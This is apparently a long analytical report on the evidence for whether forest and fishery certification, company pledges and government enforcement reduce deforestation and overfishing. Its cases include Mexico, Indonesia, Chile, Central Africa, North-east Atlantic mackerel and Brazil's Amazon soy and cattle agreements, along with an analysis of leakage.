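From 2001 to 2012, Blackman and colleagues followed 3,010 Mexican forest operations, 64 of which held an FSC certificate at some point. They measured clearing from satellite images with a resolution of 30 metres. They compared certified operations with all the others, then with the most similar ones in the same region, and then with each other before, during and after certification.

None of these comparisons showed that the label reduced clearing. Certified operations cleared slightly more, by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points a year, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. The published version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

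The label may still have had some effect. The average operation cleared only about 0.1 percent of its land a year, which left little room for improvement. Judging by the margins of error in the 2015 version, certification could have cut clearing by perhaps a quarter without the study detecting it. Satellite images of cleared land also don't show many of the things the FSC asks for, such as better treatment of workers.

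The study also compared certified forests only with forests that had government logging permits, which require a management plan. It therefore tested what the label adds to public regulation, and in Mexico the label seems to have added little, at least for deforestation. Mexico's environment ministry had promoted certification because it lacked the staff and money to enforce its own rules. Many owners also didn't think the label was worth keeping. At least 100 operations had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 still had one when Blackman and colleagues wrote the 2015 paper.

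Blackman and colleagues cite similar results from other countries. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no effect on deforestation, and one in Sweden found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification made forest owners more likely to obey the rules protecting valuable habitats.

### Indonesia

The results from Indonesia are more encouraging. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) studied villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They compared 67 villages that overlapped with FSC-certified logging concessions with similar ones in uncertified concessions. Most of the certificates dated from around 2006, so they checked whether forest loss slowed more in the 67 villages after that year.

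The label reduced forest loss by an estimated 5 percentage points. Forest loss was lower in 2006–2008 than in 2000–2006 by 20 percentage points in the certified villages and by 15 in the others, and the estimate is the difference between these two drops. Much of the drop in both groups may reflect the shorter second period. Certified villages also reported less air pollution and fewer respiratory infections.

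The finding about forest loss is fairly shaky, however. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser threshold than the usual 5 percent. The 67 villages were in just four concessions, so one unusually good company could have influenced the result a lot, and two years is a short time to judge a forest. The certified villages also ended up with more gaps in their forest, about 4 square kilometres more on average, as one would expect from selective logging, which removes some trees and leaves the rest.

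Certification can evidently have some effect on producers in a country where the state enforces its forest rules poorly. This is consistent with Bartley's finding that private rules did little for Indonesian workers, because an auditor can check whether a company has left trees standing along a river much more easily than whether its workers are free to organise.

### Chile

Heilmayr and Lambin could compare three private schemes in one country. Some properties had FSC certification, some had CERTFOR certification, and some fell under the 2003 agreement with campaign groups, which Home Depot had helped broker. Many had more than one, or none. They matched similar properties and compared how quickly owners converted natural forest to plantations from 1986 to 2001 and from 2001 to 2011.

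FSC certification alone reduced the annual rate of conversion by 0.87 percentage points, and the agreement with campaigners alone reduced it by 0.51. For comparison, the average rate across all the properties in the earlier period was 2.35 percent. CERTFOR, the industry's standard, had no statistically significant effect alone. Competition with the FSC had improved its wording but apparently did little to protect the forests.

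Together, the three schemes cut conversion by between 2 and 23 percent, which saved about 3,800 hectares of natural forest. That is small compared with the 124,000 hectares that owners converted between 1986 and 2011, and all three schemes were supposed to end conversion. The study probably understates their effect somewhat, because its second period began before the companies made their commitments.

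The FSC seems to have worked best, but the companies that joined early were already clearing less forest. Campaigners chose the targets of the 2003 agreement because those companies were clearing a lot. This matters for the dispute over where to apply pressure, because campaigns can target the worst companies, which may never apply for a label. In Chile, the campaign also helped the label by pushing Arauco and CMPC towards the FSC.

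Chile also provides some of the best evidence for pressing companies first. Its native forest law spent 15 years in parliament before passing in 2007, longer than any other law in the country's history. If campaigners had waited for it, companies would have cleared a good deal of forest that the private schemes saved.

### Gabon and the Republic of Congo

Logging roads also let hunters into remote forests, which can lose most of their large animals while still looking intact from a satellite. For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues set up 474 automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of the seven FSC-certified concessions with the nearest uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest.

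The cameras took almost 1.3 million photographs. Mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in the FSC concessions as in the others, and the difference was greater for large animals. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often, and animals weighing 10 to 30 kilograms 3.5 times as often. Animals under 10 kilograms, which breed faster and interest hunters less, appeared equally often in both. The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the FSC concessions.

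The practices of FSC-certified companies plausibly explain this. They close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other meat to eat and pay rangers to patrol. Some of these measures enforce hunting laws that the state often can't afford to police. The label therefore depends on public law here, but it also leads companies to pay for enforcement that might not otherwise happen.

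The study has no data from before certification. Companies may have sought certificates for concessions that already had more elephants, or the certified companies may have been more careful all along. Seven pairs is also a small sample, and one certified company refused to let the researchers in. WWF's Dutch and German branches and a programme that promotes certified logging helped fund the study. Still, the difference in large mammals was consistent across the pairs, and hunting explains the pattern across body sizes better than a lucky choice of concessions would.

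### What the fish label shows about fish

The evidence for fisheries is much thinner. In a 2012 study that Christian and colleagues cite, Froese and Proelss found that 31 percent of MSC-certified stocks were smaller than the size that would produce the largest sustainable catch, and that fleets were fishing 30 percent of the stocks too heavily to reach that size. Defenders of the MSC replied that a stock normally counts as overfished only when it falls below about half that size. But even in the MSC's own assessment of 45 stocks, 27 percent were depleted and 16 percent were still being fished too hard.

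Those figures cast doubt on the label's claim to mark "the best environmental choice in seafood", but they don't show whether the label changed anything. Certified stocks could be depleted and still be in better shape than most others, and they could also be improving. Measuring the label's effect would require a matched comparison like those researchers have made for forests.

Christian and colleagues instead examined the 19 formal objections that conservation groups and others had filed against MSC certifications, and found that only one had succeeded. The fisheries that kept their certificates despite objections supplied 35 percent of all MSC seafood by weight. The paper concluded that the standard was too lenient, though several of its authors worked for groups that had filed objections, including Greenpeace and Oceana.

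The Pacific hake fishery suggests they had a point. The stock had been shrinking since the 1980s, yet in 2008 managers set the highest catch limits ever. Canadian scientists took the unusual step of writing a minority report against the limits. A new assessment in 2009 supported the scientists, but the auditor ignored it because it came out after certification had begun. The MSC's adjudicator ruled that this was allowed, and the fishery got its label.

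An objector has to show that no reasonable auditor could have given the score, which is very hard to do. Objecting also costs money, and a Danish conservation group dropped its objection to a mussel fishery because of the expense. The only successful objector was Marine Scotland, part of the Scottish government. In 2010 it opposed a certificate for mackerel fishers from the Faroe Islands, which had pulled out of international talks and set their own catch limit.

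### The mackerel dispute

North-east Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of several countries, so no fleet can keep the stock healthy by itself. Their governments have to agree on a total catch and how to share it, and they have failed to do so for most of the period since 2010.

That year, the MSC warned certified fleets that they would lose their certificates unless the total catch, including that of uncertified fleets, came back under an international agreement. According to MSC's *Mackerel certificates suspended by certifiers*, the deadline passed at the end of 2011 without an agreement, and the auditors suspended the certificates even though the fleets had worked hard to get one. The fleets later regained their certificates but lost them again on March 2, 2019, after the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches, had warned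 that the stock was too small.

ICES soon revised its estimate upwards, to above the sustainable level. According to the MSC, the auditors kept the suspension anyway because governments still hadn't agreed on quotas or a long-term plan. Herring and blue whiting fisheries in the same waters lost their certificates for the same reason, according to Saving Seafood. The MSC argues in *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need* that fishers can't count as sustainable without effective management by governments, whatever they do themselves.

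The MSC deserves credit for this strictness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its label approves anything. But losing the label didn't make governments cooperate. Over 15 years, catches exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39 percent, according to MSC's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of about 174,000 tonnes for 2026. In December, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, and the European Commission objected, according to CMSCOMS's *European Commission warns of ‘irreversible damage’* (2025). Russia then raised its own quota to 67,548 tonnes without anyone's consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*.

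Retailers were also slow to react. CMSCOMS reports that north-east Atlantic mackerel still met the sourcing rules of Waitrose, a British supermarket, until May 2026, seven years after the fish lost its certification. In April the Marine Conservation Society, a British charity, started telling shoppers to avoid it, according to FiskerForum (2026).

An auditor has no power over a fleet that doesn't want the MSC label, because all it can do is take the label away. Governments have tools that the MSC lacks, such as closing their ports. In June 2026 the EU, Britain and Iceland decided to ban Russian vessels from their ports if they carried more mackerel than the agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

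The stock has since improved, at least by ICES's estimate. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that ICES advises a 2027 catch of just under 352,000 tonnes, twice its previous figure, because the spawning stock is back above the precautionary limit. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) presents the same advice as an 11 percent cut. Both can be true if fleets have been catching about 395,000 tonnes in 2026, more than double what ICES had recommended.

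Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reports that British fishers and processors welcomed the new figure and called for a wider international agreement. Sturgeon (2026), in *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*, reports that European supermarkets also want a lasting solution for mackerel and herring. This is roughly what Lyon and Salant's model would predict. The certified fleets have been pressing for such an agreement since at least 2011.

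## State enforcement or private commitments: explaining Brazil's 2004–2012 deforestation decline

The mackerel label could do little while governments disagreed about quotas, but in the Brazilian Amazon the government and companies acted within a few years of each other. Forest clearing there fell by 84 percent, from 27,772 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,571 in 2012. People who would press governments first can credit the federal crackdown on illegal clearing, while those who would start with companies can point to the Soy Moratorium, soy traders' July 2006 promise not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land.

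Judging by the evidence, the government deserves more of the credit than the traders, partly because over half of the decline came before the traders had promised anything. But the traders' moratorium also saved a good deal of forest, with help from the government's satellite maps and land registry.

### The government's crackdown

Brazil had a strict forest law well before clearing fell. Its Forest Code let landowners in the Amazon clear at most 20 percent of a property, down from 50 percent until 1996. Nepstad and colleagues (2014) argue in *Slowing Amazon deforestation through public policy and interventions in beef and soy supply chains* that the stricter limit was almost impossible to obey and made the law less credible. Officials have said informally that over 90 percent of clearing was illegal, according to Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*.

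In March 2004 the federal government presented an action plan involving thirteen ministries. The main new tool was DETER, a satellite system that compared images of the same place taken at different times and sent alerts about new clearings to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Before DETER, Ibama had relied on its own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline.

The alerts mattered because they let inspectors arrive sooner. Inspectors could fine offenders after the clearing was over, but the fines were seldom paid. If they arrived while it was still going on, they could also seize or destroy the tractors.

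The government also created more than 520,000 square kilometres of protected areas between 2004 and 2009, slightly more than the area of Spain. Many of them were in places where farming was already advancing. Protection discouraged speculators, who often cleared public forest to claim the land.

In January 2008 the environment ministry published a blacklist of 36 municipalities with heavy recent clearing. Ibama then concentrated its inspections there, and landowners in those municipalities faced stricter licensing. From July, banks could make farm loans in the Amazon only to borrowers who proved that they complied with environmental law and had a legitimate claim to their land, although small producers were exempt.

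Meanwhile, farmers had less reason to clear forest. Soy became much less profitable in 2005 and 2006, and farmers in the Amazon planted less of it. Ranchers were producing more beef per hectare and had reduced their herds. Delays in paving highways also kept some forest out of reach.

Nepstad and colleagues reviewed eight possible causes of the decline and found support for all except rewards for leaving forest standing, such as payments to farmers, which governments had designed but not fully introduced. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed, which they considered extremely difficult because so many of the changes overlapped in time and place.

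### How much of the fall came before the moratorium

The official figures can at least rule out some explanations. INPE, Brazil's space research institute, measures clearing each year from August to July, so its figure for 2006 covers August 2005 to July 2006. INPE counts only the complete removal of primary forest, in patches larger than 6.25 hectares. The figures cover the Legal Amazon, an administrative region of nine states.

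The figures below for 2004 to 2011 come from an INPE presentation, *Divulgação da estimativa da Taxa de Desmatamento por Corte Raso do PRODES* (2012). The final figure for 2012 comes from Tolentino and Constâncio (2016), who also report that clearing rose 28 percent in 2013.

| Year to July | Forest cleared (km²) | Share of the 2004–2012 fall so far | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | – | Federal action plan (March) |
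| 2005 | 19,014 | 38% | Satellite alerts, still experimental |
| 2006 | 14,286 | 58% | Alerts in regular use; Soy Moratorium (late July) |
| 2007 | 11,651 | 69% | |
| 2008 | 12,911 | 64% | Municipal blacklist (January); loan rules (July) |
| 2009 | 7,464 | 88% | |
| 2010 | 7,000 | 90% | Cattle agreement (October 2009) |
| 2011 | 6,418 | 92% | |
| 2012 | 4,571 | 100% | |

The moratorium originally applied to land cleared after July 24, 2006, a week before the end of that year's measuring period. Annual clearing had already fallen by 13,486 square kilometres by then, so the moratorium can't have caused the first 58 percent of the decline.

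The timing also weakens the case that satellite alerts drove the decline. The largest single-year fall, 8,758 square kilometres, came in the year to July 2005, when the alert system was still experimental. Other parts of the action plan and falling soy profits may have helped that year.

The blacklist and the loan rules fit the figures better. Clearing rose in the year to July 2008 and fell by 42 percent the following year. In Pará, by then the state with the most clearing, clearing hardly changed between 2006 and 2008 but fell by about 70 percent over the next four years.

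The cattle agreement came too late to explain much of the decline. In 2009 Greenpeace campaigned against Bertin, a Brazilian beef processor, and public prosecutors took legal action against slaughterhouses. The largest beef companies in the region then agreed not to buy from ranchers who cleared forest after October 2009. But 88 percent of the decline had happened by then.

These dates show what could have started the decline, but not what kept it going. Soy became more profitable again after 2006, so clearing might have returned to its earlier level if nothing had held it back. A rule that prevents a rise can save a lot of forest without lowering annual deforestation, so measuring its effect requires estimating how much forest would have been cleared without it.

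### Separating prices from policies

Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2012), in *Deforestation Slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon*, tried to estimate how much forest farmers would have cleared without the government's new policies. They began with a simple model of a farmer who already has some cleared land and can get more only by illegally clearing public forest. Each hectare costs 1 to farm, and a newly cleared hectare costs an extra Γ for the work of clearing it and the expected penalty.

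Suppose that output rises with the square root of the area farmed, that *p* is the crop price and that *A* measures how productive the farm is. A farmer who clears forest will then expand to

*T* = [*pA* / 2(1 + Γ)]² hectares

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the farmer starts with 100 hectares, *pA* is 40 and Γ is 0.25. The best farm size is then 256 hectares, so the farmer clears 156 hectares of forest. If stricter enforcement raises Γ to 1, the best size is 100 hectares and the farmer clears nothing. The farmer also clears nothing if enforcement stays weak but a fall in the crop price reduces *pA* to 25.

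The fact that the clearing stopped therefore doesn't show whether enforcement or prices stopped it. To separate the two, Assunção and colleagues studied 380 municipalities in four Amazon states from 2002 to 2009. Local clearing can affect local prices, so they used prices from Paraná, a state in southern Brazil, and weighted them by what each municipality had grown in 2000 and 2001. They found that higher crop prices led to more clearing.

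To measure the effect of policy, the study calculated how much of each municipality's land farmers couldn't legally use. A crackdown should have reduced clearing much more where farmers had little legal land left than where they still had plenty. After accounting for prices and each municipality's existing trend, the study found that clearing did fall more in the municipalities with little legal land left, both after 2004 and again after 2008.

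Assunção and colleagues then simulated deforestation without the policies. In the simulation, farmers cleared about 130,300 square kilometres from 2005 to 2009, compared with the 57,100 they actually cleared. By this estimate, the policies prevented about 73,000 square kilometres of clearing, or 56 percent of the simulated total. Simulated clearing peaked in 2005, after the high crop prices of early 2004, and started rising again in 2007.

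This is good evidence that falling prices weren't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence about which policies worked. The method attributes to policy any change after 2004 that had more effect in the tighter municipalities. The Soy Moratorium began during that period, so it may account for some of the 73,000 square kilometres. The measure of legal land came from a 2006 census, so the action plan could already have influenced it, although an alternative measure based on clearing in 2004 gave similar results.

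### Using clouds to measure enforcement

Comparing places with many inspections to places with few doesn't show whether inspections work, because Ibama sends inspectors where people are clearing forest. The places with the most inspections may therefore also have the most clearing. In the 2023 study, this simple comparison made enforcement appear to have no effect.

The study addressed the problem by using cloud cover as an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changed the amount of enforcement for reasons unrelated to how much forest people were clearing. DETER's satellite couldn't detect clearing under clouds, so Ibama received no alerts about that land and was less likely to send anyone there.

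Assunção and colleagues followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and measured Ibama's presence by the number of deforestation fines. When cloud cover in a municipality rose by 10 percentage points, the number of fines fell by 5.6 percent. Cloud cover in the following year had no such association with fines, which is reassuring because future weather can't affect this year's inspections.

Municipalities that got fewer fines because of clouds had more clearing a year later. On average, 50 percent more enforcement reduced clearing by an estimated 25 percent.

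The main concern is that clouds bring rain, which might affect forest clearing directly, so the study controlled for rainfall and temperature. It also accounted for clouds in the separate satellite images that INPE uses for its annual measurements.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Judging by the reported margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, estimated a much stronger effect, with halved enforcement increasing clearing by 44 percent.

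The study's simulations need even more caution. People cleared 69,500 square kilometres from 2007 to 2016, and would have cleared an estimated 338,000 with no enforcement at all. That is almost 34,000 a year, well above the 2004 figure. Brazil had some enforcement throughout the study, so this estimate goes far beyond the data. In a less extreme simulation, Ibama keeps issuing fines at its 2002–2004 rate, without satellite alerts, and people clear 279,000 square kilometres, which is about the 2004 level every year.

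Even so, this is the best evidence that the state's inspectors protected forest. But the data start in August 2005, so the study provides little evidence about the first and largest annual fall in deforestation.

### How the Soy Moratorium worked

The moratorium came from a short campaign. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to Amazon deforestation, and called on them to leave the region. By the end of July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. Their members handled about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer who planted soy on newly cleared land would have had trouble finding a buyer. The associations kept renewing the ban and made it indefinite in 2016.

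A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the system. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields in municipalities that grew more than a set area of soy, usually 5,000 hectares. It compared these with INPE's deforestation maps to find soy on land cleared after the cut-off date. The group later moved that date to July 2008 to match a revision of the Forest Code.

Because satellite images don't show who owns a field, the group used the Rural Environmental Registry, a government database in which landowners record the boundaries of their properties. Mato Grosso and Pará introduced it in 2009. The moratorium at first encouraged soy farmers to register and later required it. The group combined the registry with satellite data and field visits to list the farms that had broken the rule, and traders had to check the list before buying.

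The arrangement was therefore only partly private, because the traders imposed the penalty but much of the information came from the state. In *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025), INPE lists the moratorium and the beef agreements among the private-sector initiatives that rely on its data.

The moratorium could also discourage people who didn't grow soy from clearing forest. Ranchers and speculators often hoped that soy farmers would eventually want their land. Land cleared after the cut-off date was worth less because the participating traders wouldn't buy soy grown there.

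Farmers mostly obeyed the moratorium. The working group found only 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rule, 1.4 percent of the soy in the Amazon. Nepstad and colleagues report that soy production grew by 50 percent through 2013, entirely on land cleared before 2006. But farmers might have used old pasture anyway, because of Ibama's enforcement or because it was cheaper, so high compliance doesn't prove that the moratorium saved forest.

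### How much forest the moratorium saved

The most detailed analysis of the moratorium's effect, published in 2020, covers 2002 to 2016. It relies on the moratorium having applied only to soy in the Amazon biome. The Legal Amazon is larger and includes part of the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where the federal action plan applied but the moratorium didn't. The border between the two biomes cuts across states and municipalities, so land on either side is often under the same local government.

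Before the moratorium, farmers cleared 3.2 percent of the forest on soy-suitable land in the Amazon biome each year. By 2016 the rate had fallen to 1.1 percent. The researchers estimated how much of this decline was due to the moratorium in three steps.

First, they compared land in the Amazon biome that was suitable for soy with land that wasn't. After 2006, the clearing rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on the suitable land. Inspections and other measures that affected the whole Amazon can't easily explain this gap, but a change in soy prices could.

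They therefore made the same comparison in the Cerrado. There, too, clearing declined 0.42 points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. Something other than the moratorium had evidently discouraged clearing for soy in both regions.

Finally, they subtracted the Cerrado gap from the Amazon gap. This method is called triple differences because it compares two periods, two kinds of land and two regions:

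effect = (change on Amazon soy land − change on other Amazon land) − (change on Cerrado soy land − change on other Cerrado land)

Simple subtraction gives a fall of 0.56 percentage points. The full model, which uses all 279,360 sample points and controls for other differences, estimates a fall of 0.66 percentage points a year, plus or minus 0.32. Over the moratorium's first decade, that amounts to 18,000 square kilometres less forest cleared, plus or minus 9,000. Clearing was about 35 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

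The total fall on this land was 2.6 points, so the moratorium accounts for about a quarter of it. That share applies only to land suitable for soy along the farming frontier, not the whole Amazon, and to a period that runs to 2016. The estimate also leaves out any clearing that the moratorium pushed into distant regions or other countries.

The method would fail if something else had changed after 2006 only on soy land in the Amazon biome. The 2008 loan rules are an obvious candidate, because they applied to the same biome and exempted small producers, so they may have affected soy farmers more than most. The researchers accounted for the loan rules, the blacklist and the satellite monitoring, and still found a separate effect of the moratorium. Before 2006, clearing had followed similar trends on the land they compared, which also makes a coincidence less likely.

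The same research estimates that the federal action plan reduced clearing after 2004 by an extra 0.46 percentage points a year across the Legal Amazon, on both soy land and other land. The margin of error is 0.44, so the effect could be close to zero. But if the estimate is about right, the plan probably saved more forest than the moratorium did, because it covered much more land.

### Where the moratorium worked

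The moratorium officially covered the whole Amazon biome, but the working group monitored only part of it and many farms weren't in the registry. The researchers could therefore compare the results in Mato Grosso and Pará under different combinations of the three:

| On land suitable for soy | Change in the annual clearing rate |
|---|---|
| Moratorium only | −0.16 points (no detectable effect) |
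| Registry only | −0.05 points (no detectable effect) |
| Moratorium and monitoring | −1.14 points |
| Moratorium and registry | −1.15 points |
| Moratorium, monitoring and registry | −1.53 points |

This is strong evidence that the traders' threat and farm registration depended on each other. Where both were in place, clearing fell by more than a percentage point a year. The threat had no measurable effect where nobody was monitoring the land and the farm wasn't registered, and neither did registration where no buyer used it to refuse a farmer's soy.

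The differences may partly reflect which land was in each group. The working group monitored the municipalities that grew the most soy, where a ban on buying soy would matter most. Farmers who wanted to sell to the big traders also had more reason to register, and may have been more willing to obey the rule anyway. Still, a threat to refuse a farmer's crop plausibly works better when the buyer can find out where it was grown.

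The blacklist worked similarly, with the roles reversed. The government named the municipalities, and some companies in the commodity trade then imposed their own economic penalties on producers there.

### Dividing the credit

The government's early measures and the fall in soy profits are the most plausible causes of the decline up to July 2006, though it is unclear how much each contributed. After that, enforcement, the 2008 measures and the moratorium all seem to have limited clearing while soy was becoming more profitable again. The government probably contributed the most, since the estimates for public policy, even allowing for their weaknesses, are several times larger than the 18,000 square kilometres estimated for the moratorium.

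These estimates cannot be treated as shares of one total because they measure different things. The 56 percent for public policy is a share of the clearing that would otherwise have happened from 2005 to 2009, while the quarter for the moratorium is a share of the decline in clearing on one kind of land over a longer period. The estimates also overlap. Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon* credits monitoring and enforcement alone with saving almost as much forest over five years as the 2012 study credited to the whole set of policies. Climate Policy Initiative concluded that the other policies had far less effect, but they might also have helped save some of the same forest.

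Even perfect estimates for the same land and years might not add up to 100 percent. In the invented example of the farmer, either stricter enforcement or the lower crop price alone would have stopped all the clearing. If both happen, removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher could credit each with none of the fall. A researcher who introduced each one separately would credit each with all of it.

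The registry and the moratorium raise the opposite problem. Each did almost nothing alone, so removing either would have lost nearly all of their combined effect. By that test, each would get almost full credit, and their shares would add up to nearly 200 percent.

Campaigners' contribution to the decline is even harder to measure. Greenpeace deserves much of the credit for the moratorium, which the traders announced within three months of its report. Campaigners may also have helped bring about the federal action plan, which Assunção and colleagues describe as a response to rising international pressure. But the soy campaign had an advantage that campaigns elsewhere may lack, because Brazil's government had been mapping Amazon deforestation every year since 1988. The traders could therefore start enforcing their promise without first building a monitoring system that campaigners, farmers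 and officials would all trust.

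## Leakage to firms and markets that no campaign reaches

Because of leakage, the Soy Moratorium probably saved less forest overall than the estimated 18,000 square kilometres. In one simulation, more than half of the clearing it prevented moved elsewhere. The early record of Brazil's beef companies looks worse, because their promises seem to have moved clearing from some ranches to others without reducing it. But laws can cause leakage too. When the US government cut logging in the Pacific Northwest, other loggers replaced most of the timber.

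The leakage rate, *L*, is the harm that a rule displaces divided by the harm that it directly avoids. The rule's net effect is then

net effect = direct effect × (1 − *L*)

If a pledge directly prevents 100 hectares of clearing but causes 60 hectares of clearing elsewhere, *L* is 60 percent and the pledge saves 40 hectares.

### How harm moves

In reshuffling, buyers who have made a pledge take the products that were already clean, other buyers take the rest, and producers don't change how they make their goods.

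Displacement occurs when some producers change their practices but the harmful activity moves to other land or another product. For example, a farmer who plants soy on old pasture instead of newly cleared land may push a rancher to clear forest for new pasture.

Price effects can reach much further. A rule that limits production raises the price, so producers elsewhere expand. A pledge not to buy something lowers its price, so buyers who made no pledge may buy more of it.

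Suppose, using invented numbers, that farmers sell 100 shiploads of soy a year and that buyers with 40 percent of the market pledge not to buy soy from newly cleared land. Before the pledge, all buyers get the same mix of soy from old and newly cleared land. The table shows how many loads from newly cleared land each group buys.

| | Committed buyers | Other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clean loads available, before the pledge | 16 | 24 | 40 |
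| 60 clean loads available, after the pledge | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 clean loads available, before the pledge | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 25 clean loads available, after the pledge | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With 60 clean loads on the market, the committed buyers take 40 of them. They stop buying 16 loads from newly cleared land, and the other buyers take those 16, so *L* is 100 percent. The pledge saves no forest, even though an auditor would find that every committed buyer had kept the pledge.

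With only 25 clean loads, the committed buyers are 15 short and have to pay some farmers to grow soy on old pasture. Their purchases from newly cleared land fall by 30 loads while other buyers' purchases rise by 15, so *L* is 50 percent. If ranchers who lose their pasture then clear enough forest to grow five loads of soy, and higher crop prices cause another load's worth of clearing abroad, *L* rises to 21/30, or 70 percent.

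If *a* is the clean share of supply and *m* is the committed buyers' share of the market, the leakage from reshuffling alone is

*L* = *a*(1 − *m*) / *m*(1 − *a*)

when *m* is larger than *a*, and 100 percent otherwise. With 25 clean loads, raising the committed buyers' share from 40 to 90 percent cuts *L* from 50 percent to about 4.

The soy traders accounted for about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. In *Brazil's beef and soy moratoria on deforestation*, Rausch and Gibbs (2022) say the moratorium worked partly because the market was highly consolidated and its companies committed at the same time.

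The example probably overstates reshuffling, because a farmer who hopes to sell to a committed buyer in future has a reason not to clear forest now, even if other buyers would take the crop.

### Brazil's cattle agreements

The big beef companies had a much smaller share of their market. In Pará, the companies in the main agreement had only 26 percent between 2010 and 2018, less than half their share in other states, according to research quoted in Re Soil Foundation (2023).

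The cattle agreements of 2009 came in two forms. Companies' agreements with federal prosecutors were legally binding but barred purchases only from ranches with illegal clearing. The G4 agreement, which Brazil's four largest meatpackers signed with Greenpeace, barred purchases from ranches with any new clearing, legal or not. Both required suppliers to join the land registry.

Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2015), in *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*, studied four slaughterhouses in Pará owned by JBS, one of the G4 companies. They matched more than 43,000 cattle purchases to maps of the ranches. The share of supplying ranches with recent clearing fell from 36 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2013. Before the agreements, recent clearing made no difference to whether JBS bought from a ranch, but by 2013 it cut the chance of a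 purchase by about half. Purchases from registered ranches rose from 2 percent of the total to 96 percent, although state rules had required registration since 2006.

JBS clearly changed where it bought cattle, but that doesn't prove ranchers cleared less forest. About a third of its newer suppliers had less than 1 percent of their forest left, so they could easily comply with the agreements. In the three years before the agreements, the newer suppliers also cleared a larger share of their forest than the ranches that later stopped selling to JBS.

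Clean cattle were not scarce either. In 2009, 64 percent of the ranches supplying the four plants had no recent clearing, and the plants handled only 30 percent of the state's slaughter. If other slaughterhouses had similar suppliers, JBS could have kept its promise just by swapping suppliers with them.

*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) found a result close to that. It used the fact that the agreements reached different places at different times, partly because signatory companies kept buying new slaughterhouses. On ranches that joined the registry early, the agreements prevented about 6 percent of clearing. On ranches that registered later, clearing rose by a similar amount. By the end of 2014, the agreements had had no average effect on the forest around these companies' slaughterhouses, so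 *L* was about 100 percent.

A later study, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved*, is more encouraging. Levy, Cammelli and colleagues (2023) estimated the share of each area's cattle that the committed companies bought and examined how it affected clearing. They found that the G4 agreement prevented 7,000 ± 4,000 square kilometres of clearing for cattle from 2010 to 2018, a reduction of about 15 percent. If every company had adopted an effective commitment, clearing for cattle would have fallen by an estimated 51 ± 28 percent.

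The two studies can both be right. The later one covers four more years, and *Can companies end deforestation?* (Levy, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same research, reports that the commitments reduced clearing only where the committed companies had a high market share. This matches the invented soy example. However, comparing areas with high and low market share can overstate the benefit if ranchers respond by clearing more forest where the committed companies buy little. The 51 percent figure also rests on the assumption that the pattern would continue up to full participation.

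Cattle often live on several ranches before slaughter, but the companies checked only the last one. A rancher could raise cattle on newly cleared land and move them to a clean ranch just before the sale, a practice called laundering. Ranchers told Gibbs and colleagues that it was common and accepted. A typical comment was "The cows are not embargoed, only the land." Researchers who traced sales between ranches estimated that a typical direct supplier bought cattle from six other ranches each year. Counting those purchases more than tripled the number of direct suppliers with links to deforestation.

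Levy found that direct suppliers who cleared forest were more likely than others to switch to selling indirectly, but concluded that buyers who had made no commitment were a bigger problem than such laundering.

Better records could make laundering harder. Brazil already issues animal-health permits that track cattle between farms, and Gibbs and colleagues proposed making these permits public. More than a decade later, BVRio's *Tracing Responsibility* (2026) still recommended that companies trace their indirect suppliers. It presents SeloVerde, a group of platforms in Pará and other states that combine invoices with records of environmental offences, as promising.

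### Where the soy went

The 2020 analysis of the Soy Moratorium found no leakage nearby. In the Cerrado, clearing on soy land near the Amazon border didn't rise compared with soy land farther away. Clearing also didn't rise in the parts of the Amazon that the working group left unmonitored, and soy farmers didn't start clearing more of their land for other uses. The researchers thought Brazil's other forest policies might have prevented leakage. They couldn't rule out leakage over longer distances, because it might have affected the areas near the border and those farther away equally.

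Moffette and Gibbs found in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* that the moratorium pushed soy into the Cerrado, but mainly onto old pasture. The cattle agreements, which came three years later, also pushed ranching into the Cerrado, and this increased clearing. One plausible reason is that soy had already taken some of the pasture.

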